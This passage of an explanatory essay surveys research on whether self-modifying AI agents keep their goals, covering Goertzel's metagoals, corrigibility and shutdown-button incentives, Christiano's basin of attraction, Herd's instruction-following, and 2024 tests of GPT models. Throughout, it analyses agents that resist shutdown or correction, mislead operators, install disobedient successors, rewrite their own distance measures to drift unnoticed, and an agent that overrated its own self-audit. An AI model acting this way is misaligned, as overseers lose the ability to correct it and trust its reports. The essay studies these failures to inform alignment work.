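Herd thinks this kind of self-protection might keep the most central value from changing suddenly. He is less confident about other values and slower changes. A network trained on many goals might drop all but one when it reflects on itself, and a dominant shard may not detect slow drift over years of learning. He has since turned to systems that follow instructions, which would let people check for such changes and correct them.

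### How a mind judges its own rewriting

Once an agent can edit itself deliberately, its preferences about what to become matter too. In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect that a mind that modifies itself for long enough will settle into a reflective equilibrium, a state where its core preferences hardly change. Their example is an AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall. It will correct its faulty predictions, because bad predictions get in the way of almost any goal. But on reflection it will keep its desire for giant cheesecakes, because that desire leads to the giant cheesecakes it wants.

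Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Omohundro up to this point, but they are more worried about what happens before equilibrium, when the mind has a jumble of impulses and must decide which to keep. It decides by its present preferences, including any about itself. Curiosity, for example, is a rough substitute for calculating how much a piece of information is worth. Once an AI can do the calculation, it may delete the impulse unless it likes being curious. Most people do, but Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason why an AI would, and they think any kindness that developers manage to instil could be lost in the same way.

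Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with human evolution, which built people to spread their genes but didn't make them want to want that. When people reflect, they choose to love a few children instead of spending their lives in donor clinics. The outcome of reflection may also depend on accidents. Yudkowsky and Soares know several people who trace their adult philosophy to one thought they had on a particular day when they were about six, and who doubt they would have had it later that week.

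This argument relies on human examples, and its strength depends on how settled the agent's goal is when it begins to edit itself. The diamond agent's whole goal is written down in U, so it has no jumble of aims to sort out, and it would keep or delete its curiosity depending on which produced more diamonds. A trained network with many half-formed aims is in a much weaker position, because it would need sound preferences about its own rewriting as well as good aims, and Omohundro's argument doesn't show that it would have them.

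### Ways round the dilemma

In Benson-Tilsen's dilemma, integration varies by degree, from complete to almost none. In *Endo-, dia-, para-, and ecto-systemic novelty*, he also distinguishes four kinds of new understanding by how they relate to a mind. New understanding can fit in among existing ideas, as a new function fits into a program. It can cut across the whole mind, as when programmers rework their code in a different style. It can form a fairly separate subsystem, like a software library, or stay outside the mind and communicate with it through a narrow interface.

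He thinks most new ideas mainly fit into the agent's existing concepts. If the diamond agent learns that a hotter furnace grows diamonds faster, it can describe the result in its old terms, and φ counts diamonds as before. The agent has fully integrated the idea without changing its goal.

Separate subsystems offer another solution. Benson-Tilsen doubts that the shift from Newtonian to quantum physics is a good model of an ontological crisis, though people often cite it as one. Most people who learn quantum mechanics keep it alongside Newtonian mechanics and their everyday sense of how objects move, and use each where it works. An agent that learned physics this way could use quantum theory to design a reactor and still count carbon atoms with its older chemistry.

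The agent can also safely use some results without understanding how anyone found them. If a search has a unique answer that the agent can verify, the agent can ignore the details of the search, provided that the search program runs correctly. For example, the agent can check the factors of a large number by multiplying them together, but it has no comparable way to check a theory of crystal growth.

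In the 2022 essay, Benson-Tilsen himself also suggested that the agent might use its new understanding to propose actions, but take only those whose consequences have a clear meaning in the old language. It would then build a factory that makes diamonds from ordinary carbon, but hold off on one that uses carbon-14. This protects the goal but gives up some opportunities, though the agent still has to rely on its new understanding to describe the consequences accurately.

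The third step of the dilemma is also weaker than it looks. If the agent rules that carbon-14 counts, every diamond it recognised before keeps the same score, so it has met the requirement that the reading keep its role. Benson-Tilsen can still call this a shift in values, given how broadly he uses the word, but it is a much smaller change than losing interest in diamonds. The dilemma is most serious for understanding that spans the whole mind and that the agent cannot independently check. He thinks very capable minds may well need such understanding, though nobody has measured how much.

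### People who keep their values

People learn a great deal over a lifetime and seem to keep many of their values. Herd observes that most people who want to help others still want to after they gain or lose a religion, and change only their beliefs about how to do it. A religion affects a person's ideas about nearly everything, so this is some evidence that a value can survive changes throughout the mind.

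Teenagers who become nihilists are an awkward case for anyone who thinks values protect themselves, because a philosophical argument persuades them that nothing matters and their existing values don't prevent it. But Larsen notes that the phase usually ends quickly, which suggests that the values were still there. Benson-Tilsen also believes that he could decide some things about himself permanently. He says that if he were left to improve himself without interference, he would never end up torturing someone pointlessly, although he is keen to change himself radically in the long run.

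Other human examples suggest the opposite. Yudkowsky and Soares mention people who at first saw no reason to care about slavery because the enslaved weren't members of their own group, but later decided that it mattered. They also describe a driver who uses a road only to buy groceries, grows attached to it after a hundred trips, and misses it after moving away. The first change looks like an improvement and the second is harmless, but in both cases people ended up caring about something new.

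The human evidence therefore counts against the strongest form of the view, in which a large change in beliefs always changes the values too. It is less reassuring about machines. Herd points out that human lives are short and that people may keep their values only because other people's happiness continues to reward them. People also can't edit their brains in detail. A self-modifying agent could run for centuries and change any part of itself, and no one has observed a human mind under those conditions.

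### Stability without a fixed part

If any part of the agent might be replaced, designers can't simply list the parts that must stay tied to the goal, and they may not even be able to locate the goal. In *Ah Motiva 2* (2025), Benson-Tilsen considers his own liking for blueberries. His hands have adapted to picking them, his eyes to noticing them and his memory to keeping track of the nearest ones. To value blueberries he needed some way to refer to them, which he learned by handling and investigating things. He could have learned this with different hands, so no particular part is essential, but he needed some part that let him handle and investigate things. He claims only that human values are spread across parts in this way at present, and leaves open whether a more cleanly built mind would keep its values in one place.

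A requirement can apply to a job even if different parts do that job at different times. A computer may add numbers in its arithmetic unit, its memory or its graphics processor, depending on the task, but anyone can still check whether it adds correctly. Benson-Tilsen (2023) suggests that what determines a mind's effects might be a virtue the mind holds to, a tendency that reinforces itself, or a centre of control that keeps handing over to a successor. Whatever it is, it would have to survive the mind's rewriting of itself, and people would need to be able to use it to direct the mind. He concedes that some minds may contain no such thing.

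A critic objected that designers don't need a theory that covers every mind. Programmers can't verify an arbitrary program, but they can write programs they know how to verify, and the same might be true of agents. Benson-Tilsen accepted that designers may not have to understand most minds. He still thinks they need to know which elements of the mind they build will last, or they won't know what they have verified.

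Benson-Tilsen's most developed candidate for something that lasts is a value about how to decide, which he calls a process value. For example, people who value parliamentary government want a parliament to settle questions that nobody has thought of yet, by debate and negotiation under agreed rules. They needn't have an opinion about the answers in advance. He thinks a process value can extend a mind's concerns to situations that its old concepts don't cover. The diamond agent might likewise value a procedure for deciding what counts as diamond, and apply it to carbon-14 when the question comes up.

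The procedure also has to keep up with what the agent learns. Benson-Tilsen imagines a parliament that can't understand a powerful new technology. It still follows its rules correctly, but whoever understands the technology takes control. If the new thing is a way of thinking, the parliament can't even ban it without understanding it well enough to recognise it. He concludes that a process value can last only if it is open to new ways of thinking as well as new facts.

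This fits the tentative answer he gave to his own dilemma in 2022. He suggested that integrated understanding is desirable and that human values must somehow be compatible with it. On that view, aligning an AI depends mostly on integrating what it learns, and less on designing rules to control agencies that want different things. The parliament shows what successful integration might look like, but the answer is incomplete, because a parliament can keep all its procedures and still reverse every policy it once had. An agent that uses a procedure to rule on carbon-14 could later use it to admit other hard crystals, and eventually quartz, with a plausible argument at each step. To prevent that, the agent would need some way to tell an interpretation of its goal from a replacement, and valuing the procedure doesn't provide one.

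## The view that goals should change slowly

Gradualists accept that a growing mind will revise its goals, but they try to limit how fast and in what direction those goals change. Goertzel has worked out the most detailed version of this view. He expects advanced AI systems to have two competing drives. Individuation is the drive to preserve the system's existence, boundaries and identity. Self-transcendence is the drive to grow into forms that earlier versions couldn't have understood.

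In *Metagoals Endowing*, Goertzel gives the agent metagoals, which are goals about how its goals may change. He has several reasons for not locking the goal in place. A system's adaptable parts will often end up bypassing its fixed ones. An agent that deals with people can ask, bribe or bargain with them to change what it can't change itself. Human goals are also ambiguous and keep evolving, so an exact copy of any one set of them might not be coherent inside a machine.

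### Whether a capable mind needs a fixed goal

In *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?*, the blogger nostalgebraist questions whether an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can learn and reason across many domains, would have a fixed goal to protect. In the usual picture, the agent has an outermost loop, which the essay calls a wrapper. The wrapper holds one goal that nothing the agent learns can change, and it decides which of the agent's abilities to use.

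An agent that wants paperclips wins at chess through its chess routine, because its goal contains no information about how to play. People plan and reason across many domains without a wrapper (a fixed goal that directs all their abilities), and they often welcome changes in their goals. Omohundro's argument explains why an agent that already has a wrapper would keep it, but nostalgebraist points out that it doesn't explain why the wrapper would arise. This matters for safety because an agent without one might be morally uncertain and open to persuasion, as people are.

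One commenter replied that unstable goals tend to become stable. Suppose Alice turns into a werewolf at every full moon, and the werewolf wants very different things. Alice will try to chain up the werewolf or cure herself, or the two may agree to become a single agent that pursues a compromise. Both would prefer stability to constant conflict, though each would want its own goal to last.

Slow change doesn't fully answer this reply. Suppose each rewrite moves the diamond agent's goals a hundredth of the way from wanting diamond to wanting quartz. The agent has little objection to its immediate successor, but it can foresee that a hundred such rewrites will leave it wanting quartz, and it has a reason to prevent that. A gradualist therefore needs either a limit on the total change or an agent that approves of how its goals change.

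Another commenter described how an agent might come to approve. Suppose someone with ordinary rules against stealing and killing takes up utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most welfare, to help choose between charities. Guided by their old values, they look for cases where utilitarianism would overrule those values. They then amend utilitarianism, confine it to charity or reject it. The commenter expects learning systems to settle conflicts between old and new values this way by default. This fairly describes how people do moral philosophy, but the commenter had no evidence that machines would do the same.

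### Steps that shrink

Goertzel's first metagoal aims at goal stability. Write G(t) for the agent's goals at time *t*, and d for a measure of the distance between two sets of goals. The agent spends most of its effort on its ordinary goals and some on making sure that, after each interval of length N,

d(G(t+N), G(t)) < c × d(G(t), G(t−N))

where c is a fixed number below 1. In other words, each change must be smaller than the last by at least that factor.

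If the first step is 0.01 and c is 0.9, the second step is below 0.009 and the third below 0.0081. The total drift cannot exceed the first step divided by (1 − c), which is 0.01/0.1 = 0.1, however many times the agent rewrites itself. An agent that instead takes equal steps of 0.01 in one direction reaches 0.1 after ten rewrites and passes it on the eleventh. The limit grows in proportion to the first step, so a first step of 0.1 raises it to 1, which is far enough to reach quartz.

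Goertzel tries to get a stronger result from the Contraction Mapping Theorem. A function F is a contraction if, for some fixed c < 1, the distance between F(x) and F(y) is always at most c times the distance between x and y. In a complete space (one with no missing limit points), such a function leaves exactly one point unchanged, and applying it repeatedly from any starting point converges to that point. Goertzel uses F for the rule that determines how the probabilities of the agent's possible states change over a longer interval. He argues that the metagoal makes F a contraction on average, so the agent should settle into one stable pattern of behaviour.

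He only sketches his proofs, and this one has a gap. The theorem requires two different agents to grow more alike, but the metagoal only makes each agent's successive changes smaller. Suppose a diamond agent and a quartz agent, 1 apart, both follow the metagoal with a first step of 0.01 and c = 0.9. Neither ever moves more than 0.1 in total, so they stay at least 0.8 apart. A contraction would be undesirable anyway, because both agents would end up with the same goals, whatever goals they started with. The limit on total drift still holds, because it requires only that the steps keep shrinking in this way.

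Goertzel concedes that random events will keep disturbing the agent's goals, so that the changes level off at a small "tremor" instead of dying away. He compares the agent to a damped oscillator, such as a pendulum in syrup that someone keeps nudging. But gravity pulls a pendulum back to its lowest point, while the metagoal only slows the agent's goals down. The agent compares its goals with its recent ones, so nothing draws them back to the originals. Random steps of 0.01 would typically carry the goals about 0.1 from the originals after 100 steps and about 1 after 10,000.

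Goertzel lists other ways the argument could fail. The agent might put too little effort into the metagoal or bypass it through later self-modifications, or a rare catastrophe might undo many small corrections. In a second version, the metagoal also applies to itself, so the agent can revise its rule about revision, but only in ever smaller steps.

### A speed limit

Goertzel offers metagoals for designers who want goals to keep developing, which he calls moderated goal evolution. One version sets a target for how much the goals may vary in a given period. The agent estimates the largest variation that could plausibly have occurred and moves that figure closer to the target each time. For example, if the target is 0.05 a year and the estimate is 0.25, the gap is 0.20. If each year's gap must be less than half the previous one, it must fall below 0.10 the next year and below 0.05 the year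 after.

Taken literally, this rule would also require an agent whose goals hardly change to let them change more. It limits how fast goals change but not how far, so an agent whose goal shifts by 0.05 a year in one direction will get from diamond to quartz in twenty years. Goertzel accepts that the goals of such an agent may "evolve radically and unpredictably over time".

A second version is for minds with enough computing power to simulate many variants of themselves. Each step may change the goals by no more than a set amount. The agent must also keep its likely future states within a bounded range, in which any blend of two possible patterns of behaviour is also possible and small changes have small effects. These conditions stand in for the compactness, convexity and continuity that Schauder's theorem requires, and Goertzel uses the theorem to conclude that F has at least one fixed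 point. There may be several, and the agent may never reach any of them. For example, a quarter turn of a disc leaves its centre fixed, but repeating the turn moves every other point around the centre without bringing it any closer.

Goertzel proposes a search to fill this gap. The agent simulates possible self-modifications, prefers those that keep its future behaviour close to its present behaviour, and focuses on the most promising kinds of modification. Over time it should come close to a fixed point, though he calls the argument "not a strict proof". He adds that the search works only if the agent can predict what its variants would do, so the agent has a reason not to become too complicated to understand itself.

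Even an exact fixed point would not guarantee a stable goal, because it only keeps a set of probabilities constant. Those probabilities could stay the same while the agent drifted slowly between wanting diamond and wanting quartz, spending half its time on each.

Goertzel's hybrid metagoal combines the two approaches. The agent lets its goals evolve at a moderate pace when it can do so reliably, and keeps them fixed when conditions are too uncertain. If it has failed badly at its goals for a long time, it leans towards changing them even when it can't guarantee a moderate pace. If neither approach seems to let it survive or grow, it may drop both and modify itself more adventurously. These exceptions are the weakest part of the proposal. A diamond agent that ran short of carbon could settle for making quartz, and an agent that expected people to shut it down could decide that the limits no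 longer applied.

*A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (2026) applies the idea to the design of conversational agents. It describes a framework called MetaMo, which places individuation and transcendence above the agent's ordinary goals and uses a contraction condition to govern how the agent updates its motives.

### Goals that grow back

Goertzel's July 2026 post *Goals That Grow Back* adds a pull towards the original goal, which his earlier metagoals lacked. He begins with a thought experiment in which someone deletes the sentence that states an agent's goal. He thinks nothing would bring the goal back in most current AI systems. But an honest person who lost the part of the brain that held their commitment to honesty would still notice lies and remember how lying had hurt them, and would probably rebuild the commitment.

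He distinguishes three grades of having a goal. An agent has *stored* a goal if a statement of it exists somewhere in the system. The goal is *stable* if the agent can't drift away from it through deliberate self-modification. The agent *possesses* the goal if, after damage, its ordinary thinking and self-repair would rebuild both the goal and the goal's control over what the agent does.

Goertzel describes a number that is zero when the agent holds its goal securely and rises as that hold weakens. To possess the goal, the agent must keep lowering the number through its normal operation, and damage must raise it only in proportion to the harm done. Suppose the number starts at zero, each round of rewrites and damage adds 5, and repair then halves the total. The number will never exceed 10. If repair instead subtracts only 4 each round, the number grows by 1 per round without limit, even though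 no single round looks alarming.

A rewrite therefore doesn't have to bring the agent closer to its goal, as long as repair can make up for the disruption before the next rewrite. Setting the pace then means deciding how much recovery time to allow between large changes. Goertzel still wants a checkpoint to vet deliberate changes, because one approved change could be too big to repair. A checkpoint alone isn't enough, since it doesn't guard against forgetting or quiet tampering.

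Goertzel has designed tests to measure how far a goal is possessed by OmegaClaw agents, his team's self-modifying agents, which combine a language model with a symbolic memory. Experimenters would copy an agent into a sandbox and damage its goal by deleting the goal's statement, erasing the memories that support it or cutting its links to action. They would then time the goal's recovery and plot that time against the amount of damage. The plot would give what Goertzel calls the goal's regenerative depth, which is how much damage it can take and still recover. To check this measure, they would use it to predict recovery from kinds of damage they had left out of the earlier tests. Goertzel believes that OmegaClaw agents can possess goals, but he hadn't run these experiments when he published the post.

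Goertzel also proposes checking that the agent's repair rules rebuild the same goal whatever order they run in. Suppose that rebuilding from the diamond agent's memories of chemistry produces the goal of making diamond, while rebuilding from its memories of sorting abrasives produces the goal of making hard crystals. Goertzel would conclude that the agent never had one definite goal.

One of Goertzel's readers pointed out that the dial measures any movement away from the present goal, whether it is damage or a justified correction. If designers corrected the goal of an agent that possessed it deeply, the agent might treat the correction as damage and restore the old goal. This is especially awkward for a gradualist, because a goal that regrows better is also harder to revise. Another reader noted that repairing one value can harm another, so an agent with many values may never return to its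 earlier state.

### Which changes are legitimate

A limit on how fast goals can change has a similar weakness. Someone who wanted the diamond agent to make quartz could persuade it gradually without exceeding the limit, and the limit might block an urgent correction because the change is too large.

In *‘Theories of Values’ and ‘Theories of Agents’*, a dialogue between two researchers, one argues that a theory of agents has to explain which changes of value are legitimate. Agents keep meeting new kinds of things that they have no attitude towards yet. This researcher also regards beliefs and values as two aspects of one structure, so that every change of belief alters an agent's values at least slightly. On this account, real agents can't choose to keep their values fixed, and even very advanced AI systems probably won't be able to either.

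The researcher would judge a change in values by the process that produced it, not by the resulting values, because there is no neutral standpoint from which to judge those values. The researcher treats the legitimacy of such processes as an open problem. Political philosophy offers ideas such as autonomy and self-determination, but nobody has made them precise enough to give to a powerful optimiser. A strict rule against shaping someone else's values would condemn nearly all parents, so a sensible rule has to allow some realistic ways of raising a child. It should also protect legitimate changes from people who would block them, a risk the researcher thinks gets too little attention.

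*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) sets blunter limits on the direction of change. The agent has five layers of goals, from a safety constitution that nobody can alter down to the current task. A lower layer can narrow a higher one but not override it. The agent may adopt a new subgoal on its own only if it fits within the approved goals, adds no permissions, has a measurable result and a time or budget limit, and can be undone. Changes to the founding mission need the owner's approval. Under these rules, a diamond agent could decide on its own to study larger crystals, but not to switch to quartz. This protection depends on the agent continuing to interpret the upper layers as they were intended.

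### Who holds the ruler

The main objection to gradualism is that the agent measures the distance d in its own representation, so a rewrite that alters the representation can make the limit on d meaningless without exceeding it. Suppose the diamond agent compares two goals by how differently they rank the stones it can describe. To save memory, it merges diamond and silicon carbide, a common diamond substitute, into a single category of hard crystals. The goal of making diamond and the goal of making silicon carbide now rank every stone alike, so the distance between them is zero, even though nobody has edited the code for d. The agent can then switch from one goal to the other without registering any change.

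*What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (2026) sorts self-modification into four regimes by how deep the change goes. In the fourth, the system revises the criterion it uses to select or judge its own changes. *Synergetic Autonomous Intelligence* (2026) notes that this is dangerous for goals in particular, because a system that can rewrite its own test of success can certify that it has succeeded.

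Goertzel partly anticipates the objection. In the third version of his metagoal, the agent may revise its measure, d, but it must use the old measure to judge each new one, and these revisions must also get smaller over time. This would catch an agent that tried to change its goal and loosen its measure in the same rewrite. It wouldn't necessarily catch one that first merged the categories while leaving its stated goal alone, then switched to silicon carbide in a later rewrite.

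To show that the argument still holds when the measure changes, Goertzel introduces a fixed "super-metric" D, which mathematicians use to analyse the agent but the agent never uses itself. He doesn't say how closely d must follow D, but this is easy to work out. Suppose d is always at least *a* times D and at most *b* times D. If each of the agent's steps is at most c times as long as the last when measured by d, it is at most c × b/a times as long when measured by D. The limit on drift therefore holds if c × b/a is below 1. With c = 0.9, b/a must be below about 1.11, and with c = 0.5, it must be below 2. Merging diamond with silicon carbide makes *a* zero, which leaves no limit on drift.

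This is the best reply to the objection. The agent may change its concepts, and even its measure, as long as its distances stay roughly in proportion to those on a fixed scale. The reply helps in practice only if someone can measure D. Testers might do this with a fixed set of real choices, such as trays of stones that include diamond, silicon carbide and quartz. They could record what the original agent picks, then present the same trays after every rewrite. They would notice a switch to silicon carbide however the agent described the stones, but would miss a change that affected only cases nobody thought to include, such as carbon-14.

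An incident with an OmegaClaw agent suggests why the agent shouldn't do this testing alone. In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, Goertzel recounts that the agent audited seven of its beliefs about itself and found nothing wrong, but a colleague's questions then showed that several were inflated. This is only an anecdote, and the agent's figures are inconsistent, since it first counted five inflated beliefs and later credited the colleague with catching two. But the agent soundly concluded, and Goertzel agreed, that no matter how heavily designers penalise an error, the penalty can't influence an agent that doesn't detect it. Audits should therefore run on a schedule, not only when the agent notices a problem.

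The reply keeps the limit on drift by relying on a fixed scale, although Goertzel had argued that a self-modifying system would work around its fixed parts. If the scale is kept outside the agent, the agent can't rewrite it directly. This doesn't address Goertzel's other worry, that the agent will ask the people who keep the scale to change it, or bribe or bargain with them.

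## The view that outside correction can replace stable goals

Goertzel's fixed scale is useful only if somebody reads it and acts on the result. Other researchers rely almost entirely on such people, arguing that an agent doesn't have to keep its own goal stable as long as people can notice and correct drift. For example, if a year of sorting abrasives shifts the diamond agent's concept of diamond towards hardness, its operators find silicon carbide among the diamonds, stop the agent and retrain it.

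Outside correction works only if the agent allows it, and Omohundro's argument implies that it won't. An agent that has come to want hard crystals expects fewer of them if it is corrected, so it has a reason to resist. The view therefore depends on corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction even when refusing would better serve the agent's goal.

### Four requirements and a button

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) lists four things that a corrigible agent must do. It must tolerate, and preferably help with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It mustn't manipulate or deceive them. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report the damage. Finally, its corrigibility has to tile, meaning that it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it rewrites itself or builds new agents.

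Soares and colleagues argue that penalising an agent for deception gives it a reason to look for ways of misleading people that the definition of deception doesn't cover. They compare the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. They also argue that it isn't enough to make the agent unsure of its goal so that it learns from people. An agent that knows only that it should maximise people's inner satisfaction would want to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

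"Corrigibility" studies the simplest correction, a shutdown button. The agent acts, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. Its utility function is U_N, an ordinary goal, if they don't press the button, and U_S, which rewards shutting down, if they do.

That reward can be too small or too large. Suppose the diamond agent will make 100 diamonds unless its operators press the button, and there is a 50% chance that they will. If shutting down is worth 20, the agent's expected score is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60 if it leaves them alone. Misleading them means making 5 fewer diamonds but cuts the chance of a press to 10%, which raises the expected score to 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 20 = 87.5, so the agent misleads them. If shutting down is worth 200, the agent scores more if they press the button, and Soares and colleagues warn that it might do harm on purpose to make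 them press it.

A technique called utility indifference, due to Stuart Armstrong, removes both incentives by adding a compensation term to the shutdown reward:

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

Here *a* is the agent's first action. The term makes the two cases equally valuable, so the agent scores each action by what it would achieve if nobody pressed the button. Leaving the operators alone now scores 100 and misleading them scores 95, so the agent leaves them alone. It also shuts down when they press the button.

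The technique fails the fourth requirement, however, which matters most for self-modification. Suppose the agent writes software for the excavators at its mine. One version obeys the button and leads to 100 diamonds, while another ignores the button and leads to 100.01. The agent installs the second, even if runaway excavators would lower U_S by 1,000, because the compensation rises by 1,000 and cancels the loss. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent won't give up any gain, however small, to keep its successors or its own rewritten code obedient to the button. Arbital's *Utility indifference* calls the missing property a "reflectively consistent off-switch", one that the agent wants to preserve even when it can modify itself.

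The agent also has an incentive to manage the news. In one example, it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the toss, it expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button after tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so the agent's formula gives 10, as if the arm could prevent tails.

Soares and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knew how to satisfy all their requirements. One difficulty is deciding how much effort an agent should put into staying correctable. If it must put this above everything else, it may use up its resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down. Soares and colleagues prove results for one way of combining two utility functions, and suggest that a solution may have to abandon utility maximisation altogether.

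### The ravine

Paul Christiano (2017), in an essay also called *Corrigibility*, describes a different kind of agent, one that acts on the short-term preferences of its overseer, the person responsible for it. Those preferences include how the agent should respond to correction. It turns off because the overseer wants it to, so nobody has to balance one incentive against another. Christiano expects powerful AI to typically have preferences about its own utility function, which Omohundro treated as an odd exception to his argument.

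He thinks the agent needs only a rough model of its overseer to behave this way. He argues that predicting whether a plan would mislead someone is easier than devising the deception. More capable agents should make fewer such mistakes.

Christiano's central claim is that a sufficiently corrigible agent will tend to become more corrigible. An ordinary agent with a slightly distorted goal builds successors that share the distortion. A corrigible agent may also have a distorted idea of what its overseer wants, but it knows that the overseer would prefer it to have a more accurate one, so it builds successors with that preference in mind. Designers therefore need only land somewhere in a broad "basin of attraction", from which the agent moves towards acceptable behaviour, rather than hit a narrow target exactly. Christiano compares the agent's path to a walk along the bottom of a ravine, rather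 than the usual balance beam.

Goertzel's self-repairing agent might treat a justified correction as damage, whereas Christiano's agent looks to its overseer for the right answer, so a correction gives it information it needs.

Christiano calls the claim informal and attaches conditions to it. Some small changes to a mind would still knock it off course, so designers must build agents that are unlikely to undergo those changes. Corrigibility protects against gradual drift only until the drift disrupts corrigibility. An agent that learns corrigibility through training may not apply it reliably, so another safeguard is needed against that risk. The agent also can't accept correction merely as a means to long-term values it shares with its overseer, because a slight difference in those values would then make the two adversaries.

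These conditions still apply when an agent gets better at prediction. A more capable agent will know more accurately what its overseer wants, but it could know this perfectly and still stop acting on it.

Yudkowsky worries that a principle could look safe in a weak agent but have extreme consequences when a more intelligent agent reconsiders it. Christiano replies that corrigibility would influence how the agent reasons, and that the agent wouldn't treat it as an explicit principle to examine.

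### Following instructions

Herd had worried that continued learning would shift a network's goals, and concluded in 2024 that making an agent follow instructions was the more practical answer. People could tell such an agent to stop, to explain what it was trying to do, or to help them look for changes in its goals. They wouldn't have to specify human values correctly before switching it on.

Herd revised this view in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025). He still thinks getting an agent to follow instructions is easier than giving it human values, but harder than he had supposed. Developers train models to carry out the most recent instruction, and a new instruction interferes with that. If the diamond agent's last order was to make 100 diamonds, it has a reason to keep its operators from cancelling the order after 60.

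Herd suggests telling the agent to care most about the next instruction. But an agent that has shut down can't follow any more instructions, so it would have a reason to resist shutdown. His remedy is a ranked list of standing orders: shut down if told to, stay open to new instructions, and only then carry out the current one. He admits this feels like a clumsy hack, but notes that current models can already rank several goals fairly well.

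Other difficulties concern the principal, the person or group whose instructions count. The agent needs some way to recognise impostors, settle disagreements within a group and know who takes over if the principal dies. Users can also talk language models into ignoring their rules, and training that puts more weight on obedience may make this easier. A perfectly obedient agent would also carry out foolish or malicious orders.

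Finally, developers train models to refuse harmful requests and solve hard problems as well as to follow instructions. An agent with several aims and a memory can think about how the aims fit together and remember what it decided. Herd points out that it has then changed its own alignment. He thinks an agent trained only to follow instructions would be more likely to settle on that as its lasting goal. In Herd's view, Max Harms's proposal to make corrigibility the agent's only goal would avoid the problems with the last instruction and with mixed aims, but developers seem unlikely to adopt it.

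### Alignment that need not survive reflection

Another argument for relying on correction is that stable goals are dangerous. An agent with a reflectively stable goal will keep it even if the designers got it wrong, so they must get it right the first time. Reflectively stable corrigibility would solve this, but the button results show how hard that is to build. *Unreflective alignment* requires only that the agent behave well in practice, even if it would drop that behaviour after examining its own values.

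Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, note that methods of this kind were already managing language models well. They may be enough if they keep working until AI systems can take over the remaining alignment research. The paper examines whether they will, and describes one way they could fail.

Long tasks require an agent to revise its plans. Lucassen and colleagues picture these plans as a stack, with the broadest aim at the top. From top to bottom, the diamond agent's stack might be: obey the operators, make diamonds, build a factory, mend the furnace. If the furnace is beyond repair, the agent should go up a level and look for another way to build the factory. If the factory is hopeless, it should go up another level and consider the mine instead.

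The best time for an agent to step back is when doing so would change what it does next. If it steps back earlier, it wastes time remaking the same plan, and if it waits, it wastes time on a plan it will abandon. Lucassen and colleagues call this the counterfactual priority change criterion. The criterion is met when the stack contains any item from which the agent, replanning with everything it now knows, would reach a different immediate priority.

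The criterion for stepping back also applies to the agent's highest-level preferences. Suppose the diamond agent would stop obeying its operators if it thought carefully about why it obeys them. Thinking about this would dramatically change its priorities, so it meets the criterion. An agent that follows the criterion fully and whose alignment is unstable will therefore become misaligned without anyone tampering with it. The two risk factors are a habit of stepping back whenever the criterion is met, and preference instability, meaning the agent would change its high-level preferences if it examined them.

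### The 2024 tests

Lucassen and colleagues looked for early signs of both risk factors in OpenAI models that are several generations old. To test stepping back, they asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to solve quadratic equations by factoring and switch to the quadratic formula only if necessary. They interrupted copies of each solution at intervals and asked the model whether it should change its approach. A model that followed the criterion perfectly would answer yes at the point where it switched and no everywhere else. GPT-4 became noticeably more likely to say yes just before it switched, and GPT-3.5-turbo didn't.

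This result calls for some caution. Different wordings of the question gave significantly different answers, and the researchers picked one wording arbitrarily. They also say they used only equations that don't factor, but both equations in their sample transcripts do. In one transcript, GPT-3.5-turbo had already found the correct roots when it recommended trying something else.

A second experiment measured how well four models adapted to new information. Each model chose repeatedly among three levers that paid 50, 100 and 150 on average, with random variation. GPT-3.5-turbo did worst, none of the three GPT-4 models was consistently best, and no model reliably settled on the highest-paying lever.

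The third experiment tested preference instability with the card game Dominion. The researchers drew 50 random sets of six cards, asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 which card they would rather have from each pair in a set, and looked for cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. They then asked the model whether it wanted to remove each cycle. GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo and chose to remove them every time, under all six wordings of the question, while GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes kept them.

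Lucassen and colleagues read the first and third results as preliminary evidence that both risk factors grow with capability. They admit that GPT-4's more consistent preferences could mean that models are either approaching a stable form of corrigibility or on the way to losing it. Results from two models can't establish a trend, and a model that makes its ranking of cards more consistent may have no inclination to stop obeying people.

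For *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (2025), Herd looked for later tests. As of September 2025, he considered this experiment the most relevant and had found none that directly studied how models reason about their top-level goals. In a test session he held with Claude Opus 4.1, the model came up with the idea of preventing its future self from reinterpreting its goals. One conversation is weak evidence, but it is relevant because a model that acted on this idea could make a mistaken interpretation permanent.

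### Correction also has to stay stable

An agent that accepts correction still has parts that can change, and each of them affects whether the correction takes effect. Suppose the diamond agent identifies its operators as whoever writes to its control channel. Over time, scheduling programs send most of the messages there, and the agent's concept of an operator shifts to centre on the channel. It still "obeys its operators", but when an engineer who has lost her password shouts at it to stop, it treats her as a bystander. Herd imagines a similar reinterpretation, in which a model decides that being helpful means following earlier entries in its context window (the text it is currently working from) and doesn't require humans.

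Outside correction also depends on the agent's planner. A planner that looks only one step ahead may count a safety check only as a delay and leave out the benefit of catching an error later. A poor standard for what counts as understanding can be just as harmful. An agent that is 95% sure it knows what its operators would say may stop asking them, even if it is usually wrong. So outside correction still requires the agent to keep a stable relation to the people who correct it.

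Supporters can reply that this relation is simpler to keep than a full set of human values, because the operators can answer questions and remind the agent who they are after every rewrite. This is a good reply if the alternative is to write down everything people care about. It is weaker if the alternative is a goal like diamond, which has an exact definition. Herd's questions about impostors and succession show that "operator" doesn't yet have one.

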